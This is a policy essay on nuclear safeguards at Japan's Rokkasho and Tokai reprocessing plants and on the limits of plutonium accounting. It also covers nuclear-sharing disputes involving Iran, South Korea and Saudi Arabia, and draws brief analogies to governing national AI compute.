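Inspection starts before a plant opens. The operator gives the IAEA drawings of the tanks and pipes, and inspectors compare them with what the builders have installed, because a hidden pipe could carry plutonium past every instrument. Most public information about this work at Rokkasho, Japan's large plant on the northern tip of its main island, comes from *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a report for the US Department of Energy. The IAEA judged that slightly fewer than 100 of the plant's hundreds of tanks mattered for safeguards. It helped calibrate those by adding known amounts of liquid and recording the instrument readings at each level. Inspectors watched three full calibrations of the most important tanks and at least one of the next most important group, and they relied on the operator's data for the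 rest.

Inspectors could not check everything, and parts of the plant become too radioactive to enter once it is operating. At the IAEA's request, a European Commission laboratory built a laser scanner to record the layout of pipes and equipment so that inspectors could spot later changes. In 2009 the scanner still needed modifying before it could go back into contaminated areas.

The second step is to measure what goes in. Cameras above and below the water watch spent fuel arrive, and radiation detectors show which way each assembly is moving. Machines then cut up the fuel and acid dissolves it. The solution flows into an input tank, where the operator makes the first accurate measurement of the plutonium by multiplying the liquid's volume by its plutonium concentration. Instruments calculate the volume from the pressure needed to push air through tubes in the liquid, and a laboratory finds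 the concentration from a sample. The Japanese built an exact copy of the tank in advance for testing. Even so, sleeves around the tubes in the real tank trapped air and distorted the readings, and the operator had to cut the sleeves out at great cost.

Most of the plutonium leaves the plant as product, but some leaves in the waste, either stuck to pieces of metal cladding or in the liquid that the plant turns into glass. Inspectors can't measure the plutonium in waste directly, so they count neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel, and infer the amount from the ratio of plutonium to curium in the dissolved fuel. Experts have disputed whether undissolved fuel has the same ratio.

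The accountants then compare the books with the measured stock:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

In a conventional inventory, the operator stops the plant and washes it out before measuring. Near-real-time accountancy calculates the material balance every few days or weeks while the plant runs. The operator at Rokkasho does this about every ten days, at a moment when most of the plutonium is in tanks that inspectors can check. Some equipment never stops, such as the columns that separate plutonium from uranium, so the operator built scale models and used them to develop formulas for estimating what is inside.

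Between measurements, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved or opened anything. Rokkasho has about 70 cameras and more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems. Inspectors also take their own samples and use a tracking system to prove that each one came from the right tank. A laboratory on the site analyses them, which avoids the delay and cost of shipping plutonium samples to Austria. The IAEA shares the laboratory with Japan's inspectors, so each side needs procedures to ensure that the other can't alter its results.

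When Tokai was running, one inspector was on duty for each of the three daily shifts, and more came for the monthly inventory. Rokkasho is remote, so its safeguards depend more on unattended equipment, with random sampling and short-notice visits. Ehinger and Johnson still consider well-trained people on site the most valuable resource.

Sources disagree about who should own the equipment. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), a conference paper from the plant's operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), and the nuclear company Orano, favours splitting the signal from the operator's own instruments and giving inspectors an authenticated copy, which saves space and avoids duplicating equipment. Ehinger and Johnson recommend separate instruments for each party wherever possible, because proving that nobody had tampered with shared ones was difficult and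 expensive. JNFL has a commercial interest in the cheaper method, but Ehinger and Johnson accept that some sharing is unavoidable in a cramped plant.

### The methods came after the demand

Few of these methods were in use when Japan asked to open Tokai. When the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York from 1969, its inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and wrote down the readings. The 1977 settlement led to the Tokai Advanced Safeguards Technology Experiment, or TASTEX, in which the United States, Japan, France and the IAEA tested new techniques at the working plant. These included more accurate pressure gauges, a way of fixing tiny samples on resin beads for transport, continuous monitoring of the liquid in tanks, and near-real-time accountancy.

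Some of the ideas came from elsewhere. American laboratories had been developing instruments since the early 1970s and tested many of them at Barnwell in South Carolina, a large plant that lost its purpose when Carter stopped commercial reprocessing. European researchers developed a quick way to measure plutonium concentration for the Karlsruhe plant. Tokai mattered mainly because it was a working plant where the IAEA had to use the new methods, and because governments were willing to pay for them.

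Researchers began studying near-real-time accountancy at Tokai in 1978, but inspectors did not use it there until 1991. In 1987 the IAEA began a 28-task improvement plan, which showed that it did not understand the plant's operations well enough, that the builders had not made safeguards a priority, and that early attempts to add safeguards had been unusable or inadequate. For roughly its first ten years, Tokai separated plutonium under inspections that the IAEA itself later found weak. If Washington had insisted on proven methods before giving consent, it would have had to refuse in 1977, and Japan would have had no working plant in which to prove them. The 99-tonne limit was a compromise that restricted how much could go wrong while the methods were immature.

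The problem came back on a larger scale in the 1980s, when Japan decided to build a plant at Rokkasho that would process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, against about 100 at Tokai. Nobody had a model for inspecting a plant of that size. Japan paid for much of a forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing), which met from 1988 to 1992 and included more than 50 experts from France, Germany, Japan, Britain, the United States, the European Commission and the IAEA. They recommended sharing designs with inspectors early, near-real-time accountancy, independent cameras and seals, authentication of the operator's instruments, computerised data collection, an on-site laboratory and further research.

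Construction at Rokkasho began the year after the forum ended, so the safeguards planners had a better start than at Tokai, but they still repeated some of the earlier mistakes. Johnson and Ehinger (2010) report in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* that the IAEA could not say in detail what it needed when it first saw the designs, and that JNFL's contracts made changes very difficult. The inspectors' data system came too late, when the plant was nearly built, which they call "a costly and frustrating experience". Safeguards took effect on 31 March 2006, eighteen years after talks with the IAEA began. Some data centres, by comparison, are built in a year or two.

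### What accounting cannot detect

The accuracy of plutonium accounting depends on how much plutonium a plant handles, and published figures for Rokkasho differ. The common figure of 8 tonnes a year assumes that plutonium makes up 1 percent of the 800 tonnes of fuel the plant can process annually. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant's operator, JNFL, expects 0.6 tonnes of plutonium from the first 70 tonnes of fuel and 3.2 tonnes a year once it processes 400 tonnes annually. The second rate is 0.8 percent, which would yield 6.4 tonnes a year at full capacity. This figure is better because it is based on the operator's own plan for the fuel it will process.

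The IAEA expects a well-run reprocessing plant to measure its annual plutonium balance with a standard error of about 1 percent of the plutonium it handles. For Rokkasho at full capacity, that is 64 kg, or eight significant quantities. If the plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, it would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Accountants can distinguish a loss from a bad measurement only if the loss is several times larger than the standard error. If inspectors set their alarm so that an honest plant triggers it only 5 percent of the time, it sounds when 105 kg, or 1.645 standard errors, appears to be missing. A theft would have to be twice that size, 3.29 standard errors, to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the alarm. The table applies this calculation to three plants. The Tokai row assumes fuel with the same 0.8 percent of plutonium.

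| Plant | Fuel a year | Plutonium a year | Error at 1 percent | Loss detected 95 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, Germany | 30 t | 0.3 t | 3 kg | 10 kg |
| Tokai | 100 t | 0.8 t | 8 kg | 26 kg |
| Rokkasho, planned for fiscal 2030 | 400 t | 3.2 t | 32 kg | 105 kg |
| Rokkasho, full capacity | 800 t | 6.4 t | 64 kg | 211 kg |

Material accounting at Karlsruhe could nearly detect the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg, about one bomb's worth). At Rokkasho's full capacity, it could reliably detect only losses of 26 significant quantities or more. If somebody took 8 kg over a year, the alarm would sound about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than if nothing were missing. Detecting that loss reliably would require a measurement error of about 0.04 percent. Ehinger and Johnson say that everyone involved always recognised that measurement alone could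 not detect the diversion of one significant quantity from a commercial plant.

Frequent balances help detect a sudden theft. If Rokkasho ran evenly all year with 36 balances, each would cover about 180 kg, and a 1 percent error would be less than 2 kg. Inspectors could then detect a one-off loss of about 6 kg. This estimate leaves out the error in measuring what is inside the equipment, which does not shrink when balances are more frequent. Applying the same 5 percent false-alarm rate to each balance would also produce nearly two false alarms a year. Someone could still take 220 grams in each period, far below the error, and have 8 kg by the end of the year. Adding up the results over many periods makes slow theft harder, but a gauge that always reads slightly low would look the same.

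This is why Rokkasho has so many cameras, seals and unannounced checks. If they show that nobody has opened an unexpected route out of the plant, inspectors can more easily accept a small discrepancy in the accounts as an error. The safeguards depend on several imperfect checks that a cheat would have to defeat together, and nobody can put a single probability on their combined reliability, as inspectors can for the accounting error.

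### The shortfalls at Tokai

Two discrepancies at Tokai show how inspectors respond when plutonium accounts don't balance. The first, which became public in 1994, was at a plant that made plutonium fuel next to the reprocessing plant. About 70 kg of plutonium, almost nine significant quantities, had stuck as dust inside the sealed cabinets where workers handled it. The operator and the IAEA knew roughly where it was but could not measure it precisely. A 15 percent measurement error, for example, would have left more than 10 kg uncertain. After pressure from the IAEA, the operator spent roughly $100 million dismantling and cleaning the equipment and installing new cabinets. By late 1996, it had reduced the amount of stuck plutonium to less than 10 kg.

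The second discrepancy was larger. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg, or about 3 percent, less plutonium over 25 years than the fuel should have contained. Officials traced most of the shortfall to liquid waste, cladding and radioactive decay, and attributed the remaining 60 kg or so to measurement error.

Part of the explanation is that the expected amount was an estimate. A reactor operator calculates how much plutonium its fuel contains, and that figure differs from what the reprocessing plant measures after dissolving the fuel. Ehinger and Johnson report that Tokai's records showed a consistent bias for each type of reactor. The IAEA now leaves out the reactor's figure and compares the fuel manufacturer's data with the reprocessing plant's measurements. The IAEA had found another innocent cause at Karlsruhe, where the operator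 was filtering samples before analysing them and so missing undissolved particles of fuel.

Nobody has produced evidence that Japan diverted any of this plutonium. But a government that had diverted some would also say it went into the waste, and the explanation came after the shortfall had built up for a quarter of a century. The remaining 60 kg is more than seven significant quantities. The case for Japan's innocence therefore rests partly on other evidence, such as the absence of any sign of a weapons programme. That evidence is stronger because the Additional Protocol, a treaty that took effect in Japan in 1999, lets inspectors look for undeclared activities. In 2004 the IAEA first concluded that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

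Small differences between measured and recorded amounts of plutonium are routine. Japan's Cabinet Office reports in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) that the country's reprocessing plants had 3.2 kg less plutonium than their books showed in 2025, although neither plant processed any fuel that year. The fuel plant had 0.5 kg more than recorded. The explanations offered are measurement error and plutonium that sticks to equipment.

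### Rokkasho and the plutonium stock in December 2026

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant was supposed to open in 1997, and electricity customers pay for its delays. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rokkasho redux* (2024), test runs from 2006 to 2008 revealed problems with turning the waste into glass, and new safety standards followed the Fukushima accident of 2011. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) describes the latest postponement as the 27th.

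The current deadline for completing the plant, the end of March 2027, looks doubtful. In June, Kansai Electric Power's *使用済燃料対策ロードマップの進捗状況に関する福井県へのご報告* (2026) kept the target because JNFL would carry out several remaining steps at once. But the governor of Aomori, where the plant is, had already said that completion "will definitely be delayed", as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). A July schedule, Fukui Prefecture's *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026), listed inspections, construction work and accident training still to finish. On 7 September JNFL was still preparing an amended application for approval of its design and construction, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026). Even if JNFL meets the deadline, it does not plan to cut up any fuel until the second half of fiscal 2027, which starts in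 October.

Japan already has a large stock of separated plutonium. At the end of 2025 it owned 44.4 tonnes, of which 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France, where companies had reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract. The total was unchanged from a year earlier, but the amount in Japan had risen by 1.3 tonnes because France shipped back fuel made from Japanese plutonium. The total was about 47 tonnes at the end of 2017, so the stock has so far fallen by less than 3 tonnes under the policy of reducing it.

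Japan's plutonium stockpile may soon grow again. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects reactors to use about 0.7 tonnes in fiscal 2026, the same in 2027 and none in 2028. Rokkasho could add up to 0.6 tonnes in 2027 and 1.4 tonnes in 2028, taking the total to 45.0 tonnes by March 2029. In 2030 the plant is due to separate 3.2 tonnes, more than four times what the reactors are expected to use in fiscal 2026. The commission calls the increase temporary, since plutonium needs about four years to go from Rokkasho through the fuel plant to a reactor, and it asks the utilities to use more. If they can't, the government can keep to its principle of holding no plutonium without a purpose only by running Rokkasho more slowly.

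Japan also publishes less detail about the stock than it used to. The government once listed holdings by facility and process, according to Matsukubo's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, published by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. Since the release for the end of 2022, the government has combined JNFL's plutonium with that of the state research agency. The IAEA still receives the detailed accounts, so its checks have not weakened, but foreign governments and citizens who want to judge for themselves have less information.

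### Latency and the reasons to comply

The separated plutonium in Japan alone is enough for more than 1,200 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Among the nine countries that agreed to publish their holdings, no other state without nuclear weapons has even 50 kg on its territory. The IAEA counts all of Japan's plutonium as usable in weapons, although some is inside finished fuel, which takes extra work to process, and all of it comes from power reactors, which makes it less convenient for weapons than plutonium produced for the purpose.

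Japan's breakout time is uncomfortably short. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, but it estimates that turning the material into bomb parts takes one to three weeks. Inspectors could therefore meet their target and still give the warning too late. However, permanent inspectors would notice an open seizure much sooner, and Japan would also need a weapon design and a way to deliver the weapon, neither of which it is known to have. The largest national AI clusters raise the same problem of late warning.

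In June 2026 the IAEA again reported no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in Japan. Japan's record of compliance is now almost fifty years long, which weakens the claim that a state will misuse a dangerous technology simply because it has it. But the record does not show that inspection kept Japan from building nuclear weapons. The United States had promised to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, which removed Japan's main military reason for building its own. A violation would have put that alliance and Japan's supply of reactor fuel at risk, and the Japanese public strongly opposed nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Any of these might have been enough without inspection.

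Those political conditions are changing. In July, Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi called for an open debate about nuclear weapons (Johnson 2026, *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*). The government is considering revising its 1967 pledge not to make, possess or host them. In an April poll, 75 percent of respondents wanted to keep the pledge and 21 percent wanted to revise it. If Japan dropped only the ban on hosting American weapons, its treaty commitment not to make or acquire its own would still apply.

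Kommersant's *Япония позволила себе табуированную лексику* (2026) reports concern in China and Russia about the debate. Dai Huaicheng of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association said that the 44.4 tonnes could in theory make several thousand warheads, according to 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*. His figure includes the plutonium in Britain and France, which Tokyo could not simply take. China, for its part, did not report its own civilian stock for 2024. Still, the 9.9 tonnes would worry a government that doubted Japan's intentions. IAEA inspections check where the plutonium is, so they cannot settle doubts about what a future cabinet will decide.

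Accommodation gave Japan a reason to help build the inspection system. Japan paid for much of LASCAR, and JNFL, the plant's operator, lent the IAEA an expert at no charge and bore the largest share of the cost of the safeguards. A government that wanted its plant approved had much more interest in making inspection credible than one that had been refused. That interest was strongest while Washington could still withhold consent. In this respect, the 1977 settlement, with its two-year limit and cap on tonnage, is a better model than the thirty-year consent that replaced it.

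## What nuclear history shows about sharing and denying technology

Japan kept its promises, but it also had an American security guarantee, a public hostile to nuclear weapons and the money to help pay for its own inspections. Other states that lacked those advantages have wanted the same technology. Suppliers helped some and refused others, and the results show how far an AI regime can rely on Japan's example.

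### What Article IV promises

In 1977, Japan based its claim to reprocess fuel on Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The article's first paragraph protects every member's "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided that the member keeps the treaty's ban on spreading nuclear weapons. The second paragraph requires members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Neither paragraph mentions enrichment or reprocessing.

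According to *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026), negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deliberately left out a right to fuel-cycle technology and a duty on suppliers to provide fuel. Several governments proposed amendments to add them, but the negotiators did not adopt these. The United States said that the duty to facilitate exchange would not override its export laws or force suppliers to sell. It also told other governments that they could enrich uranium under safeguards, and the Johnson administration repeated this to the Senate in 1968. A member that has the technology may therefore enrich uranium, but no other country is obliged to supply it.

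Many developing countries reject this reading. They argue that "the fullest possible exchange" covers the whole fuel cycle, and that the treaty does not distinguish between sensitive and ordinary technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), now 48 exporting states, makes that distinction in its voluntary guidelines, which discourage sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology and go further than the treaty requires.

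Goodman thinks there is "little empirical evidence" that export controls have infringed anyone's rights. He notes that IAEA spending on technical assistance grew from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50 percent more than prices, population and new members can explain. Over the same period, nuclear power spread from six countries to more than thirty. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for thirty years, so he is defending a system he helped to run, but his figures are still good evidence that controls have not kept most countries from nuclear medicine or electricity.

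In the 1970s the United States objected to proposed exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that the United States stopped the exports or tightened the safeguards in every case, at least in part. Whether blocking such exports breached Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on whether the article covers enrichment and reprocessing, a question the negotiators chose not to settle. An AI agreement that promised "peaceful access" without specifying whether this included training frontier models would probably start a similar dispute.

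### Do civilian programmes lead to weapons?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) is the best-known study linking civilian nuclear help to the spread of weapons. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 agreements in which one state promised another civilian nuclear technology, materials or know-how. He found that recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. He argues that civilian help makes a later bomb cheaper, and that a threatened government finds the cheaper option harder to resist.

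However, an agreement can have little practical effect. Miller notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor.

In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied a narrower category, "sensitive" assistance, which covers transfers such as enrichment or reprocessing technology and bomb designs. He found that states receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He was also one of four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in a published exchange, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig's result is less surprising than Fuhrmann's, because states that receive bomb designs have usually sought them. But sensitive assistance does not always lead to a bomb. Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai, which French engineers designed,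 would fit the category, and Japan has not built nuclear weapons.

Brown and Kaplow reported in 2014 that states receiving fuel-cycle assistance from the IAEA were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspects nuclear technology as well as promoting it, so the finding casts doubt on the assumption that an international body can safely share a dangerous technology. The study has the same weakness as the others, because governments choose which projects to request, and one that is considering a bomb has more reason to request fuel-cycle projects.

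Miller instead asked whether countries that have power reactors, or are building them, are more likely to start a weapons programme. His data cover every country in every year from 1954 to 2000. The table shows his raw figures, with the number of starts calculated from his percentages.

| Country's situation in a given year | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
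| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25 percent | 14 |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 0.17 percent | 1 |
| No reactor running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20 percent | 11 |
| Reactor running or under construction | 780 | 0.51 percent | 4 |

Richer and more industrial countries are more likely both to build reactors and to be capable of building bombs, which could explain the apparent link between nuclear energy and weapons in the last two rows. Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for differences in wealth and industry or in politics and security. In seven of them, having an energy programme was associated with lower odds of starting a weapons programme, but in none was the effect statistically significant at the 95 percent level. Of the seventeen countries that pursued weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without.

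Only fifteen weapons programmes started in 47 years, too few to rule out a large effect. A rough calculation from the last two rows gives a 95 percent range for the odds ratio of about 0.8 to 8, so a reactor programme might slightly reduce the odds of a weapons programme or multiply them by eight. Adding controls doesn't solve this, because the number of cases stays small. Miller acknowledges the problem and replies that most of his estimated effects are small and negative, whereas the conventional view predicts a large positive one. That is a fair reply to people who claim a strong link, but it doesn't support those who cite the study as proof that nuclear power promotes peace. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, criticises this misuse in *Pro-nuclear environmentalists in denial about power/weapons connections*.

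Miller gives two reasons why energy programmes might restrain a government that has the technical means to build a bomb. One is that they attract attention. In sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of weapons programmes, he found that the assessments underestimated the weapons programme 15 percent of the time when the country also had an energy programme, and 52 percent of the time when it did not. But they overestimated it 48 percent of the time when there was an energy programme and 15 percent when there was not, so assessments of countries with energy programmes were hardly more accurate overall. The declassified assessments may also be a biased sample.

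The other reason is dependence on foreign suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In 1977 Taiwanese officials discussed American demands over their nuclear programme, and most said Taiwan had to accept them because reactors would soon supply half its electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned to get plutonium for bombs as a by-product of its power reactors, but it switched to reactors that ran on American enriched uranium because they were cheaper, and came under American inspection. France chose reactors that needed no foreign fuel and used them to make plutonium for its bombs.

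The second restraint works only if the state lacks its own fuel cycle, so Miller's results support supplying reactors much more than enrichment plants. The AI equivalent of a reactor would be a cluster that runs other people's models, and an enrichment plant would correspond to a cluster that can train frontier models. Washington could restrain Taiwan because it could cut off the fuel, but governments asking for sovereign AI want to escape that kind of power.

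In the abstract for a Belfer Center seminar, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller proposed that an energy programme can also restrain proliferation by serving as a hedge, which reduces the incentive to build weapons. Japan's plutonium fits this idea, since a government that could build a bomb later has less need to build one now. But such a hedge is the same thing as latency, and it reassures the state that has it more than it reassures the neighbours.

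### Why suppliers' choices distort the figures

Suppliers chose which countries to give nuclear help, so none of these studies is a randomized experiment. The factors behind those choices may themselves have made nuclear weapons more or less likely, regardless of the help.

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann used agreements signed from 1950 to 2000 to study why suppliers share nuclear technology. He found that suppliers mainly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democratic suppliers also favored other democracies. He found very little evidence that concern about proliferation decided who got help. States with dangerous enemies make attractive partners but also have the strongest reasons to want a bomb.

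Comparing states that received nuclear assistance with those that did not can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 100 states face a serious threat and 100 do not, and that 10 percent of the threatened states and 1 percent of the safe ones will seek a bomb whether or not they receive help. Suppliers help 80 of the threatened states and 20 of the safe ones. Of the 100 states that receive help, 8.2 percent seek a bomb, compared with 2.8 percent of the rest. Assistance appears to nearly triple the risk, although it has no effect in this example.

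The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If suppliers refuse the governments they most suspect, the remaining recipients will be unusually trustworthy, and assistance will look safer than it would if everyone received it. Japan's good record may partly reflect this selection, because Washington renewed its consent for an ally it trusted.

Recipients also choose whether to build reactors. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all started building power reactors after they had begun to pursue weapons, so their energy programmes can't have caused that decision. Miller reduces this problem by relating reactors in one year to weapons decisions in the next. Researchers can also control for military disputes or alliances, but not for a government's private intentions, which a supplier most needs to know.

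Denying technology also has a selection problem, because a government determined to get a bomb can avoid the civilian route. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely without other countries noticing. In 1983 the CIA saw no identifiable weapons programme and thought Iraq's progress would depend on a foreign reactor. By 1991 Iraq was probably a few years from a crude weapon. Miller also cites research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with modest skills can build centrifuges at home, and that most countries that did so escaped detection at the time. Very few countries could make advanced AI chips secretly, so withholding chips should be harder to evade than withholding centrifuges, though it won't stop a state from downloading a model.

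Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, concludes in the magazine Asterisk that political choices did more than technical barriers to keep nuclear weapons to nine countries. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Robichaud credits security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against the weapons. About two dozen states have kept some ability to build them. If he is right, who has the technology matters less than whether they have reasons not to misuse it, and a supplier would find it hard to write those reasons into a contract.

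### Iran: declared and undeclared enrichment

Critics of national enrichment usually cite Iran. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. The following year the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities, and in 2005 its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The American government concluded that the secret work was meant to produce weapons. Iran maintains that its programme is peaceful and claims a right to enrich under Article IV. Goodman argues that the right protects only activities that comply with the treaty's other articles, and that secret activities do not comply.

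The main difficulty at Natanz was finding what Iran had hidden rather than inspecting a declared plant, because safeguards under the original treaty system applied to material that a state declared. The Additional Protocol, the stricter agreement that Japan accepted in 1999, is meant to close this gap by letting inspectors visit undeclared places and collect information on research, imports and centrifuge manufacture.

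Iran applied the protocol under a 2015 deal with six powers. The deal also limited Iran to about 5,000 working first-generation centrifuges and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, which lengthened its estimated breakout time from two or three months to about a year. President Trump left the deal in 2018 although Iran was complying, and Iran suspended the protocol in 2021, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns for tighter controls. Iran then began enriching uranium to 60 percent. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and were at war with Iran in July 2026, partly to end its ability to make a weapon, as Africanews' *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026) reported.

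Nuclear history gives some support to both sharing and denying technology. Iran used a peaceful justification to build most of what a weapons programme needs, which favours denial. But the limits and inspections agreed in 2015 worked while all parties kept to them, and the United States was the first to withdraw. An arrangement that allows national capability under verification can last only if the supplier also keeps its promises.

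Inspection also did not protect Iran from attack. Many of the nuclear programmes covered in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards when other states targeted them. A state that accepts inspectors to reassure its rivals may get little protection in return, which weakens its reason to accept them.

### South Korea: refused what Japan was allowed

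South Korea began a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s and planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to end nuclear trade and security support, and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors, unless South Korea gave up the plant. South Korea abandoned the plant and, by the end of the decade, the weapons programme. During the same period, the United States let Japan open its own reprocessing plant at Tokai.

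The difference was partly justified, because Japan had a finished plant and no known weapons programme, while South Korea had a weapons programme but had not yet built a plant. In 2004 South Korea also admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA. The quantities were far too small for a bomb, and the IAEA's board did not refer the matter to the Security Council.

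Denial succeeded in South Korea by the usual measure, because the country has no nuclear weapons, but it did not end demand for the denied technology. South Korea now exports reactors and still cannot freely reprocess American-origin fuel, and successive governments have compared their treatment with Japan's. Under a 2015 agreement with Washington, South Korea may enrich uranium to less than 20 percent if a high-level commission of the two governments agrees. The Arms Control Association describes this arrangement as a pathway, whereas Japan has advance consent to reprocess, which is much firmer.

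In November 2025 the United States and South Korea published a joint statement after talks between Presidents Trump and Lee Jae Myung. The United States said it supported the process leading to South Korean civil enrichment and reprocessing, within American law and the two countries' 2015 agreement. After almost fifty years, Seoul had won support for its claim but not the terms Japan has. The statement gave no date or size for any plant, and the 2015 agreement still required both governments' consent.

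For an AI regime, the length of the dispute matters as much as the result. South Korea stayed an ally and kept its treaty commitments despite the denial and unequal treatment. But suppliers had to defend their refusal for decades, and South Korea's alliance gave them leverage that they would not have over every state.

### Saudi Arabia: enrichment as part of the bargain

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026 that could lead to the first American transfer of enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons. The administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington on 3 December 2026, predicts that the agreement will take effect later that month. It also warns that the Democratic majorities elected in November could make the agreement hard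 to carry out.

The U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement permits enrichment only after the two governments complete a two-year study and agree in writing. Enrichment could start at up to 5 percent uranium-235 and rise to 20 percent after another study. One option is a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run so that Saudi staff never handled the centrifuges. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia may pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study finds against enrichment.

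The limit of 5 percent is weaker than it sounds, because most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). For uranium that contains a fraction x of uranium-235, they use the value function V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), and the work needed is

SWU = product × V(product) + waste × V(waste) − feed × V(feed)

with all the masses in kilograms. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb, which is about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent. The table compares three starting points. It assumes that the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 when the plant starts from natural uranium, and the natural level of 0.7 percent otherwise. The last column is for a plant just big enough to fuel one large power reactor, which needs roughly 20 tonnes of 5 percent uranium a year, or about 144,000 SWU.

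| Starting material | Amount needed | Work still to do | Time at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,100 kg | 5,400 SWU | 14 days |
| Uranium at 5 percent | 580 kg | 1,200 SWU | 3 days |
| Uranium at 20 percent | 130 kg | 430 SWU | 1 day |

An operator that has enriched uranium to 5 percent has already done 78 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and at 20 percent it has done 92 percent. Breakout time is the time needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Calculated breakout times are theoretical minimums, because the operator would first have to rearrange the centrifuges, and inspectors might notice. The size of the plant affects breakout time far more than the permitted enrichment level does. The 2015 deal with Iran provided a year of warning mainly by limiting the number of centrifuges. By the same reasoning, limiting the number of chips in a national AI cluster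 is better than relying on a promise to keep training runs below a threshold.

Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. A separate safeguards agreement would let the IAEA inspect "covered sites", where the two countries work together, on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there. It apparently would not let inspectors demand access to undeclared sites elsewhere in the country. Iran's secret work escaped inspectors because they lacked that kind of access. The Arms Control Association points out that the NSG's nonbinding guidelines make the protocol, or an equivalent arrangement, a condition for supplying enrichment technology.

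The case for the deal is that the United States would have lost its influence by refusing. Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to China or Russia instead, according to Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). The Arms Control Association doubts this threat because neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology so far, and Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell reactors together with a lifetime of fuel. The association opposes the deal, but its point about Russia's commercial interest is strong. American companies also want to sell reactors worth tens of billions of dollars, so safety was not the only reason to agree.

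The double standard is obvious because Washington was pressing Iran to give up its enriched uranium when it reached the deal with Saudi Arabia (De Guzman, 2026, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb if Iran did. The day after the announcement, Trump said that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel under the Abraham Accords, a condition that does not appear in the deal's text.

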